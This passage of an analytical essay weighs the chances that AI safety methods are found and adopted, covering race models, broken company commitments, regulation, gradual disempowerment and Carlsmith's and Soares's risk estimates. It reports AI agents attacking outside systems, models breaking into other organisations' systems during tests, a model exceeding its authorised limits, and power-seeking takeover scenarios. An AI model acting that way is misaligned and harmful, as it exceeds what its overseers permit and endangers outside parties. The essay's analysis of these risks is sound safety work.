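Sceptics still doubt that safety methods will work on the strongest systems. In December 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that there was no reason to think anyone could align a superintelligence. That is too strong if he means there is no relevant evidence, because the experiment with Sonnet and Opus provides a little. But he is right that nobody has demonstrated a method for aligning a system far more capable than its supervisors.

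Any estimate of T should therefore specify which systems it covers. For known failures in systems like those of 2026, researchers have methods that greatly reduce the failures without eliminating them, so pessimism about making any progress is no longer reasonable. For systems that people can't supervise directly, T depends mainly on whether people can recognise when an AI's safety research is bad. Researchers could start to test this by planting errors in automated work on problems with known answers and counting how many the reviewers miss.

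## Judging the chance that working methods will be used

A working safety method protects people only if developers use it properly in the systems they build. A is the chance that they do. It is in one way easier to judge than T, because AI companies have been making safety promises for years and anyone can check whether they kept them, whereas nobody can yet test a method on a machine far more capable than its supervisors.

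### Why a method might go unused

A developer may reject a safety method because of its drawbacks, but these vary greatly between methods, and some methods benefit the developer overall. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward answers that human raters prefer, began as a safety technique. It also made chatbots more helpful, which gave companies a strong reason to adopt it.

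Other methods offer no such benefit. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest category, with 31 papers, was better use of human feedback. No paper was mainly about keeping a model harmless when it might be misaligned, and only one was about model organisms. Companies have since published more on deceptive models. Delaney and colleagues write that safety research can benefit a company commercially by improving its reputation, helping it comply with regulations, or making its products more useful. If a method does none of these things, its use depends on the goodwill of whoever runs the company.

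Competition makes any expense or delay harder to accept. A drug company can accept long clinical trials partly because its rivals have to run them too. An AI developer that spends an extra six months on checks can't be sure its rivals will do the same unless the law requires them to.

Secrecy can also keep a method from spreading. Delaney and colleagues note that some safety research also makes systems more capable, so publishing it could help competitors or foreign governments. Publishing the details of a defence may also help attackers get around it. A company can therefore have legitimate reasons for withholding a method that its rivals need. Secrecy about how a company trains and monitors its models also affects A, because outsiders can't tell whether the company uses the methods it claims to use.

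### The race to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of how competition affects safety when n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

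A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to µ, so µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Abandoning all precautions adds one point to a team's score, which is a small advantage if µ is 10 and a decisive one if µ is 0.1.

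Any team in this model can choose s = 1 and run no risk of disaster. A working method therefore already exists in the model, and disasters happen only when a team doesn't fully use it.

Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable either team is. Both start at s = 0.9, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.9 to it, because its AI would succeed 90% of the time, and losing is worth nothing, so the team gains about 0.009. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut adds a 0.01 chance of disaster, so the team loses 0.005 on average. Because the gain is larger than the loss, the team lowers its safety.

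Its rival makes the same calculation, and both keep cutting until s = 0.5, where the gain and the loss from another cut are each 0.005. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. It would have been 0.5 if both had stayed at complete safety, but neither team could bring that about alone.

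For any number of equally ignorant teams, the equilibrium is s = µ/(en) when µ is less than en, and complete safety otherwise. Armstrong and colleagues also analysed teams that know more. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take greater risks. If every team knows every team's capability, the leading team's safety depends on its lead, Δ. With e = 1, a team that loses gets nothing, so the runner-up will cut its safety to overtake whenever the leader's safety is greater than Δ. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to Δ to stay in front. For other values of e, it chooses Δ/e, again up to 1.

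With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, but they can lower it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With the importance of skill (µ) at 4 and enmity (e) at 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. Only weak teams cut corners on safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

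Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when nobody knows any team's capability. The race can be more or less dangerous when teams know only their own capability than when they know everyone's, depending on the enmity between them and how much skill matters. In 2013, the researchers thought real developers knew almost nothing about capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Developers now publish test scores and can try one another's products, so the last column of the table probably describes their position better.

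The model also shows how technical research could raise A. Suppose researchers halve the amount that complete safety takes off a team's score, from one point to half a point. This has the same effect as doubling µ. In the table's first row, the three risks would fall from 50% to 0%, from 67% to 33%, and from 67% to 42%. Safety methods that lower a team's score less would therefore partly address Karnofsky's doubt that racing programmers would adopt a safety theory.

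The direction of these effects is more believable than their size, and the percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes a single race with one winner, in which every team dislikes every other equally and knows exactly how dangerous its choices are. A real developer that underestimates the danger would cut safety more than the model predicts. But real developers also release one product after another, and customers or regulators can punish them for a visible failure, which gives them a reason for caution that the model leaves out.

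### What became of the promises

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, reported that the team never received anything close to that amount, citing half a dozen people familiar with its work. They said OpenAI's leadership routinely rejected the team's requests for extra chips, and one said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

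OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team got only around 1–2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the 20%, so the team had little to hold the company to. One of Kahn's sources said the promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On the last reading, a team that had received 1–2% after ten months had no grounds for complaint yet.

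Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. The sources also disagreed about whether the trouble began before or after Sutskever joined a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by promising rigorous testing and more safety work as models became more powerful. The episode bears on T as well as A, because OpenAI had given a research project too few chips rather than refused to use a finished method. It is still strong evidence that a company can break a public commitment when its products need the same chips.

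Anthropic's main commitment was more specific. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of written rules for developing dangerous models, it pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the race model's last case, in which the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. The change is bad news for A because Anthropic had made safety central to its reputation. If competition can weaken Anthropic's commitment, companies that care less about safety are unlikely to resist the same pressure.

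In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could make secrecy less of an obstacle. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that found the auditor inconvenient could leave.

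### When companies did stop

The same companies also gave up valuable time in 2026. After its agents attacked outside systems in July, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that was preparing its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. After Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, the company stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

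OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping most training and testing of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

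The shelved release is the best evidence that A is not close to zero. A company with a finished product and eager competitors ran a safety test, got a bad result and held the product back, though no law forced it to. The pauses are weaker evidence, because they followed incidents that had already embarrassed both companies and drawn the authorities' attention. They also lasted only weeks, and companies would find it much harder to accept a method that delayed every new model by six months.

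All of these decisions depended on someone noticing that a model had misbehaved. A company that would stop if it noticed a failure may carry on if the failure is hidden, so A depends partly on the same measurement problem that makes T hard to estimate.

### What the law can add

Laws can make A depend less on the character of a company's leaders, and they can impose a safety cost on all competitors at once. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, ordering a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300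 million, which gives it a financial reason to adopt a safety method that costs less than that.

California and Illinois have also passed laws on AI safety. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. A developer that breaks its own plan can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so promises that used to be entirely voluntary are now partly enforceable. But the developer writes the plan and can change it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. Each penalty is also small for the companies covered by the main duties, which have annual revenue above $500 million, so $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

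These laws mostly require companies to assess and report risks, and leave them considerable choice of methods. Regulators can demand a better method once one exists, but they need enough expertise to recognise it and enough independence to insist on it. The Commission has not had its powers long enough to show whether it will use them against a leading developer.

An estimate of A should therefore depend on how much the method burdens developers. They will very probably use one that improves their products or adds almost no burden. The events of 2026 suggest that leading companies will sometimes accept delays of a few weeks, at least after a visible failure. There is little reason to expect all of them to accept delays of months or a permanent loss of performance, unless a law with serious penalties applies to their rivals too. A single company's refusal may be enough to allow a disaster,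 so the conduct of the most careful developer is a poor guide to A.

### When every system obeys its operator

Even if every developer adopts a method that makes AI systems do what their operators want, society could still fail, because people with obedient machines can produce a result that none of them intended. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, approach this problem by looking at how people delegate tasks to AI. They observe that most technical research on catastrophic risk had concerned "single/single delegation", in which one person or unified organisation delegates to one AI system, and they expect this arrangement not to last.

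Once someone has a powerful system that obeys, outsiders will want a share of the control, and the people who built it may quarrel over how to use it. The builders will have a financial reason to sell copies, and other research groups will try to reproduce its abilities. The result is multi/multi delegation, in which many people direct many interacting systems. Critch and Krueger give the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a small example. Interactions between competing investors' automated trading programs produced the crash, and a program could have contributed to it while following its owner's instructions perfectly.

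They also describe a more extreme case, in which idealistic founders might set up companies run entirely by AI, hoping to make manufacturing or finance more efficient. If similar companies took over mining and other primary industries, they might eventually supply one another with everything they needed. They would then need nothing from people, so people would have no leverage over how the companies used land and resources or what waste they produced. No single developer would have decided to create such an economy, so no one in particular would be responsible for making it safe.

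Critch and Krueger do not predict that this will happen. They point out that governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. The precedent is encouraging, but 14 years is a very long time at the pace of recent AI development. Critch and Krueger recommend working on the technical problems of multi/multi delegation before the world urgently needs the answers.

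In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in more detail how people could lose control without any AI trying to take it. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because both need people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on what they want. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as officials and soldiers. Even a brutal state has had to keep enough of its population alive and cooperative to function.

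If AI does nearly all of this work more cheaply, that dependence disappears. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't. A government that raises its revenue from AI profits has less reason to listen to voters, and AI can help it predict and suppress protests. Culture may change too, as machines produce more of what people read and watch. Kulveit and colleagues argue that each change makes the others harder to resist. For example, companies can spend their growing wealth on lobbying for less regulation. If the state redistributes that wealth, citizens come to depend on a government that no longer needs them. People might stay comfortable for a long time while losing influence, but in the worst case they could no longer get the land, energy or food they need to survive.

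Each AI in this scenario may do exactly what its operator asked. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the wider process. They suggest measuring human influence, taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of important decisions. The cost of safety is a problem for whole economies too, because, as they admit, the more these measures reduce profits, the stronger the incentive to evade them.

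The main reply accepts much of the mechanism but disputes who would lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, points out that people would still have income if their wages ended, because they own the companies, land and machines and will keep owning them by default. All income goes to these owners if AI systems earn no wages, and governments can tax any wages the systems do earn. Most people might lose their influence, but the few who own capital or run governments and AI companies would keep theirs. With truthful AI advisers, these few would see any threat to their position and could cooperate to prevent it. The prediction is therefore that power will become extremely concentrated among a few people unless AI is misaligned. The notes also give a guess that, with alignment solved, all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than either that concentration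 or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power. Competition gives a company a reason to let AI make its decisions, but not an obvious reason to let AI keep the profits. The objection is weaker if the people at the top have less control than they appear to. A chief executive who would like to slow down may be replaced by someone who wouldn't, and owners depend on the state to protect their property. The factor of ten is also a guess. Even if the objection is right, a world in which a few dozen people hold nearly all power would be a disaster for almost everyone else.

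According to the notes, a gradual process would also leave time to respond, with the help of powerful AI, once people understood it better. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also expects people to respond. He complains that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes each problem worse but omit the feedback that would slow it down, such as political resistance and open conflict. He argues that people act on what they believe AI will do to them, just as depositors who believe a sound bank is about to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. The expectation of very powerful AI could therefore cause upheaval before it arrives.

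Jedlička is right that a population would be unlikely to lose its power without resisting. But Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, and argue that it would weaken as states and companies came to need people less. Strikes, for example, work because employers need workers. If people wait to resist until the problem is obvious, most of them could already have lost the means to do so.

A does not include this kind of failure, which could happen even if developers adopted a working method everywhere and used it exactly as intended. Research can still help, but it has to deal with many people and systems at once. Delaney and colleagues counted company papers up to July 2024 and found none specifically about the safety of interacting AI systems. They did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to study it.

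## Combining the two chances

T × A is the chance that researchers find a working method in time and developers then use it. Suppose T is 0.3 and A is 0.2. These figures are invented for illustration, because nobody has measured either chance. The chance of success by this route is then 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. In 70% of cases nobody finds a working method in time, and in the other 24% a method exists but developers don't use it.

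A 94% failure rate is high, but whether to do more research depends on its marginal effect, which can be large or small at any overall chance of success. If more technical work raises T by one percentage point, the chance of success rises from 6% to 0.31 × 0.2 = 6.2%. If political work raises A by one point, it rises to 0.3 × 0.21 = 6.3%. Each kind of work is worth less when the other is likely to fail, because success requires both a technical result and developers who adopt it.

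Other invented figures show how far the overall chance can mislead:

| T | A | Chance of success | Gain from one more point on T | Gain from one more point on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 6% | 0.2 points | 0.3 points |
| 30% | 2% | 0.6% | 0.02 points | 0.3 points |
| 3% | 20% | 0.6% | 0.2 points | 0.03 points |
| 90% | 80% | 72% | 0.8 points | 0.9 points |

The chance of success is 0.6% whether A is 2% and T is 30%, or A is 20% and T is 3%. But raising T by one percentage point adds ten times as much to the chance of success in the second case, because the gain is proportional to A. Doubt about adoption is therefore a direct reason to value technical research less. Doubt about the methods may lower its value indirectly, if a low T is a sign that the problem is so hard that each further point would take an enormous amount of work.

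The two kinds of work also make each other more valuable. Doubling either T or A would raise success from 6% to 12%, and doubling both would raise it to 24%.

Dividing the field's total contribution by the number of people in it is also the wrong way to estimate what one more researcher adds. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a lone researcher would have almost no chance and that each doubling of the field adds three percentage points to T. A field of 1,024 people has doubled ten times, so T is about 30%, or 0.03 points per person. The next three points would take another 1,024 people, and the first of them adds only about 0.004 points, a seventh of the average. With A at 0.2, that person raises the chance of success by roughly one in 120,000. Real returns may follow a different curve, because some projects produce nothing until they have a complete team, and a few exceptional researchers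 may account for most of the progress.

### Cases that are open to influence

AI might turn out to be safe without any new method, so a 94% chance that this route fails does not imply a 94% chance of catastrophe. In a 2023 talk, *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI distinguished three scenarios by whether anyone can affect the outcome. In a "bumper" scenario, like a bowling lane with barriers along the gutters, things will almost certainly go well whatever people do. In a "shipwreck" scenario, catastrophe is almost certain whatever people do. In a "tightrope" scenario, careful action can prevent catastrophe, so this is the only one of the three in which more work is useful.

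Garriga-Alonso expects current strategies to be enough. Yampolskiy doubts that anyone can make advanced AI safe, which comes close to predicting disaster. Despite this difference, both views imply that more safety research would achieve little.

Suppose that 20% of cases are open to influence (another invented figure) and that the earlier figures for T and A hold in those cases. One more point on T then adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 points overall, and one more on A adds 0.06. This discount is correct only if T and A describe the open cases alone. If an estimate of T already includes the hopeless cases, where T is zero, applying the discount counts those cases twice.

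Garfinkel advises people who work on these risks to "condition" mostly on being in a tightrope scenario, even if it isn't very likely. This is good advice for choosing between safety projects, because no project can change the outcome if disaster is impossible or inevitable. But the probability matters to someone choosing between safety research and, say, malaria prevention, so Alexander Saeri's write-up of the talk goes too far in saying that people should mostly act on this assumption regardless of its probability. If only 0.2% of cases are open rather than 20%, the gain from a point on T falls from 0.04 points to 0.0004, and malaria prevention looks much better.

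Which scenario the world is in depends on how much protection AI turns out to need. It is in the bumpers scenario if weak constraints on developers are enough, and in the shipwreck scenario if AI needs stronger constraints than any government could impose. Garfinkel pictures the risk as a curve that rises as systems become more dangerous and falls as protections catch up. Measures that are far from sufficient can still lower the peak or bring the risk down sooner. His examples include unenforced safety standards and tests that are only moderately reliable.

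T × A probably understates what research can achieve, because it counts a method as either working or not and so leaves out partial benefits. A test that catches half of all dangerous models would not make AI safe, so it would not count toward T. But if companies withheld the models it caught, it would halve the number of dangerous models released.

### Importance and leverage

Garfinkel had raised a more basic doubt in his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* He was addressing effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them found a simple argument persuasive: what happens in the long run matters most, technology will greatly change the future, and AI will probably change it more than most technologies, so working on AI is a good way to shape the future.

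Garfinkel largely accepted the premises but denied that the conclusion followed. Steel, electricity and the steam engine transformed the world, yet it is very hard to say what one person could have done early in their development to make a lasting and predictable improvement. He imagined an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to turn out well for people today. The change was enormously important, but it isn't clear that the Englishman could have done much about it. Garfinkel called what was missing "leverage". To have it, a person must find something that could still go either way and whose outcome will foreseeably stay good or bad far into the future.

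The example is a stronger argument against vague hopes of making AI go well than against research on a particular failure. The Englishman had no specific, permanent disaster in mind to try to prevent. If AI systems permanently took control away from people, the result would be lasting and foreseeably bad, so it would meet that part of Garfinkel's definition. It would still be an open question whether anyone can change the chance of this happening. A commenter on *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* asked how accelerating change would affect the comparison. It probably favours the safety researcher, because if the decisive systems arrive within decades, work done today has much less time to lose its effect than anything the Englishman did in 1780.

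Garfinkel also found the published case for catastrophic accidents thin. It consisted mostly of *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays, which came before the rise of deep learning. They often relied on imagined cases in which a single system suddenly surpassed all others and pursued a simple, badly chosen goal. He pointed out that machines could already be trained to do things nobody can specify exactly, such as recognising faces, so it was unclear why human preferences should be uniquely hard to learn. The evidence has improved since then, because researchers now measure deception and rule-breaking in real models, though these experiments show only that failures happen and not that one would be permanent.

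Despite his criticisms, Garfinkel was fairly optimistic about AI safety and governance as fields to work in. He knew of no cause that was highly assured of improving the distant future, so he didn't think it fair to demand that assurance from AI work. AI work at least had plausible ways to help, which in his view put it well ahead of most alternatives. It was also extremely neglected, since probably fewer than 100 people in the world were working on the technical or governance problems with very long-term effects in mind.

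Delaney and colleagues counted 80 company papers, which suggests that the last reason is weaker now. In the invented example where each doubling of the field adds three points to T, one more person adds about a tenth as much to a field of 1,000 as to a field of 100. His other reasons are comparisons with other attempts to influence the distant future, so they matter little to someone who would rather help people alive today.

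### When one project changes both chances

The calculation so far holds A fixed while T rises, as if finding a method and getting people to use it were independent. Even if the two are connected, T × A is still the chance that both happen, because A is the chance of use *given* a working method. But a connection changes how much a project is worth and makes A easy to misjudge.

Research can raise both chances at once. It can make safety methods less burdensome to use, which greatly reduced the danger in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. It can also supply evidence that leads companies and governments to act. OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the results of its own safety tests. If a project raises T and A by one point each, the chance of success rises from 6% to 0.31 × 0.21 = 6.51%. That gain of 0.51 points is more than twice the 0.2 points from raising T alone.

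A burdensome safety method may add much less to the chance of success than the simple calculation suggests. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, observes that such a method also hinders people who want to use safe AI to defend against unsafe AI. Suppose more research raises T by five percentage points, but only by finding a method so slow that developers would use it 4% of the time. With A at 20%, the simple calculation gives a gain of one point (0.05 × 0.20), but the actual gain is 0.2 points (0.05 × 0.04). The gain depends on the chance that developers will use the additional method, which may be very different from the average for all methods.

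T and A may also rise and fall together because they depend on the same conditions. If half of all possible futures are calm, with T at 50% and A at 35%, and a race between developers makes the other half frantic, with T at 10% and A at 5%, then T averages 30% and A averages 20%. Multiplying these averages gives 6% again. But the chance of success is 17.5% in the calm futures and 0.5% in the frantic ones, which averages 9%. Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure because most working methods appear in calm futures, where developers are also readier to use them. In this example, if a working method exists, the chance that developers adopt it is 9/30, or 30%.

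The example is invented, but the mistake is easy to make. Someone who estimates A from how companies behave today, without asking in what kind of world researchers would have found a working method, may set it too low. A could also be lower than it looks, because early technical success might make governments complacent or research might give developers false confidence.

Technical and political measures can also partly replace each other. Garfinkel groups the protections into knowledge of how to build safe systems, defences such as monitoring and reliable shutdown, and constraints such as licensing or limits on access to chips. If knowledge and defences are good enough, governments can manage with looser constraints. If researchers never find a reliable method, strict constraints might still stop anyone from building dangerous systems. T × A omits that way of avoiding catastrophe, so pessimism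 about T is not a reason to give up on all political work.

### Which outcome needs many things to go right

The product T × A comes from a short list of things that must happen for research to succeed. A longer list makes success look less likely. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, gave a much longer one in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) and put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at more than 90%. "Disjunctive" means that any one of many failures would be enough to cause ruin.

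Some of Soares's conditions concern the state of the world. There must be a way to use early AGI that prevents disaster, a leading organisation must know and accept it, and that organisation must have enough time, without governments interfering. Others are technical. Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of this work before they have an AGI to study. The organisation must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and avoid splitting up or leaking its technology. The full list has about 16 items, and Soares says it is incomplete.

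Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, set out a chain of conditions for the opposite outcome. His report concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. The systems also make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. He estimated the chance of each condition on the assumption that all the earlier ones hold:

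| Condition for catastrophe by 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
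| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Companies now compete to sell AI agents that plan and act, so a reader in 2026 could reasonably put the second condition near 100%. That change alone would raise the original product to 6.4%.

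The choice of list matters most to someone who has no firm view. Suppose that person guesses 70% for each condition. If six conditions must all hold for catastrophe, its chance is 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12%. If the list instead gives six conditions for survival, survival has the 12% chance and catastrophe about 88%. The estimate changes without any new information about AI because an unmet condition means survival on the first list and catastrophe on the second.

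Yudkowsky calls one version of this error the "multiple stage fallacy". People divide an outcome into many stages, hesitate to give any stage a very high probability, and end up with a product that is too low. Carlsmith acknowledges that it is hard to fully imagine having learned that the earlier conditions were true, and that a catastrophe could happen without all six. But he adds that using very few steps can hide conditions that really are necessary. When he put low and high estimates into his chain, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also tried a version with three conditions and another that listed the ways things could go well. The answers hardly changed, but he had deliberately kept his figures consistent and thought the exercise did little to remove bias.

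Soares accepts that his 16 conditions are correlated, since a civilisation able to solve one of the problems is more likely to solve the others, and that a very good technical solution might make up for bad coordination. He therefore does not multiply the conditions together. He concludes that the chance of survival is greater than the simple product, and that adding more conditions cannot push it below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. So the length of his list is much weaker evidence than it appears. His pessimism rests mainly on a judgement that humanity will handle AGI badly, for which he cites the American government's response to COVID-19, including its early ban on private testing. That response is relevant, but AI developers' decisions to hold back systems in 2026 are more direct evidence, and that evidence is mixed.

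The list also omits a condition that a commenter on Soares's post raised, objecting that Soares had assumed an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Carlsmith treats this as a separate question in his chain, and he gave only a 40% chance that even trillion-dollar failures would grow into a permanent loss of human power. Someone replied to the commenter that AlphaGo Zero surpassed some 2,500 years of human Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. This shows how quickly a machine can overtake people in a game with exact rules and unlimited practice, but it is much weaker evidence about a struggle for control of the world.

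The direction of the list does not explain the whole disagreement. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares put his own numbers into Carlsmith's shorter chain for catastrophe:

| Condition in the shorter chain | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
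| Unsafe systems in use cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| All of these together | about 5% | about 77% |

Soares thought even 77% was a bit too low, partly because he might have committed the multiple stage fallacy himself. Both men used the same three conditions, so most of the difference between their estimates comes from what they believe about AI. They disagree most about what unsafe systems would do once in use.

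How useful one line of research seems also depends on whether a chain lists conditions for catastrophe or for survival. Carlsmith's chain lists conditions for catastrophe, so breaking any link is enough to prevent it. If research made safe systems as easy to build as unsafe ones, it would remove nearly all of the risk he describes. In a chain of conditions for survival, the same achievement would satisfy only one condition. In the opening example, even raising T to 100% would leave only a 20% chance of success, because the chance of adoption would still be 20%.

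Anyone using T × A should therefore ask what would happen if either part failed. A low A would take away most of the value of finding a method if the first failure was permanent, but it would matter much less if developers could ignore the method, recover from the result and try again. A critic can make A look as small as he likes by dividing adoption into more steps, since five steps at 70% each come to only 17%. Such a figure is credible only if he estimated each step assuming the previous ones had succeeded, and if missing any step would leave people unprotected.

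## Weighing a small chance against very high stakes

A person can accept that safety research will probably fail and still think it worth funding, because so much depends on whether it succeeds. This high-stakes argument has five premises:

1. Advanced AI could cause human extinction.
2. More safety research would make extinction less likely.
3. Extinction would be an enormous loss, since it would at least kill everyone alive.
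4. The value of a project is its expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together.
5. Nothing else that the money could buy has a higher expected value.

If all five are true, people who want to do as much good as possible should fund more research. Many people accept that research has a small effect but still reject the argument, either because they think its defenders exaggerate the loss or because they distrust any calculation that multiplies a tiny probability by a huge value.

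### Counting only people now alive

About 8.3 billion people are alive today. In the invented example where 20% of cases are open to influence and A is 20%, raising T by one percentage point raises the chance of success by 0.04 percentage points. If every such success prevents an extinction that would otherwise have happened, the research saves 0.0004 × 8.3 billion, or about 3.3 million, lives in expectation. If that increase in T costs $1 billion (another invented figure), the cost is about $300 per expected life saved.

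Health charities are a demanding comparison, because the best of them save lives cheaply. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* lists average costs per life saved from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for mosquito nets. At $3,500 a life, $1 billion would save about 286,000 people. Safety research would do equally well if the same money cut the risk of extinction by 0.0034 percentage points, or about 1 in 29,000.

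The invented effect of 0.04 points is about 12 times that, so research comes out ahead even if the estimate is ten times too high. But it would just break even with the health charity if a point on T cost $12 billion, or if developers would use a working method 1.7% of the time instead of 20%. If only 0.2% of cases were open to influence, saving one expected life would cost about $30,000, and the health charity would be more than eight times as cost-effective.

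A factor of 12 is a small margin for a calculation based on guesses. Some of the disasters that research prevents might have killed far fewer than 8.3 billion people. Research may also make the least progress on the risk of extinction, since a system that could kill everyone is probably harder to supervise than one that could only cause a blackout. If a project added one point to T on average but only a fifth of a point in the cases that threaten extinction, each expected life saved would cost about $1,500. The health charities also mostly save children under five, who have more years ahead of them than the average person.

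The health figures are uncertain too. GiveWell (2021) rounds them up to the nearest $500 to avoid seeming too precise, and they are averages of past grants, which may have cost less per life saved than the next grant will. For two malaria medicine grants in March 2024, GiveWell estimated a cost per life saved of about $3,500 in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo. Those figures differ by nearly a factor of two, even though many good studies have measured the medicine's effect. We have no such measurements of T and A, so an estimate of the effect of safety research could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

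Governments have a much lower standard to meet than donors. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more on preventing global catastrophes, without any special concern for the distant future. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at $10 million or more. The United States has about 340 million people, so cutting extinction risk by 0.04 percentage points would save 136,000 Americans in expectation. At $10 million each, that is worth about $1.4 trillion, counting only American lives. A $1 billion programme would pay for itself if it cut the risk by only 1 in 3.4 million.

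Shulman and Thornley think advocates should make this case in politics, because voters have not agreed to large sacrifices for people who may live millions of years from now. Their argument is convincing about governments, which already spend large sums to reduce small risks of death. It doesn't show that a donor should choose safety research over mosquito nets. The donor needs an effect more than 100 times larger than the American government does, because nets save lives far more cheaply than the measures governments usually fund.

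### Adding future generations

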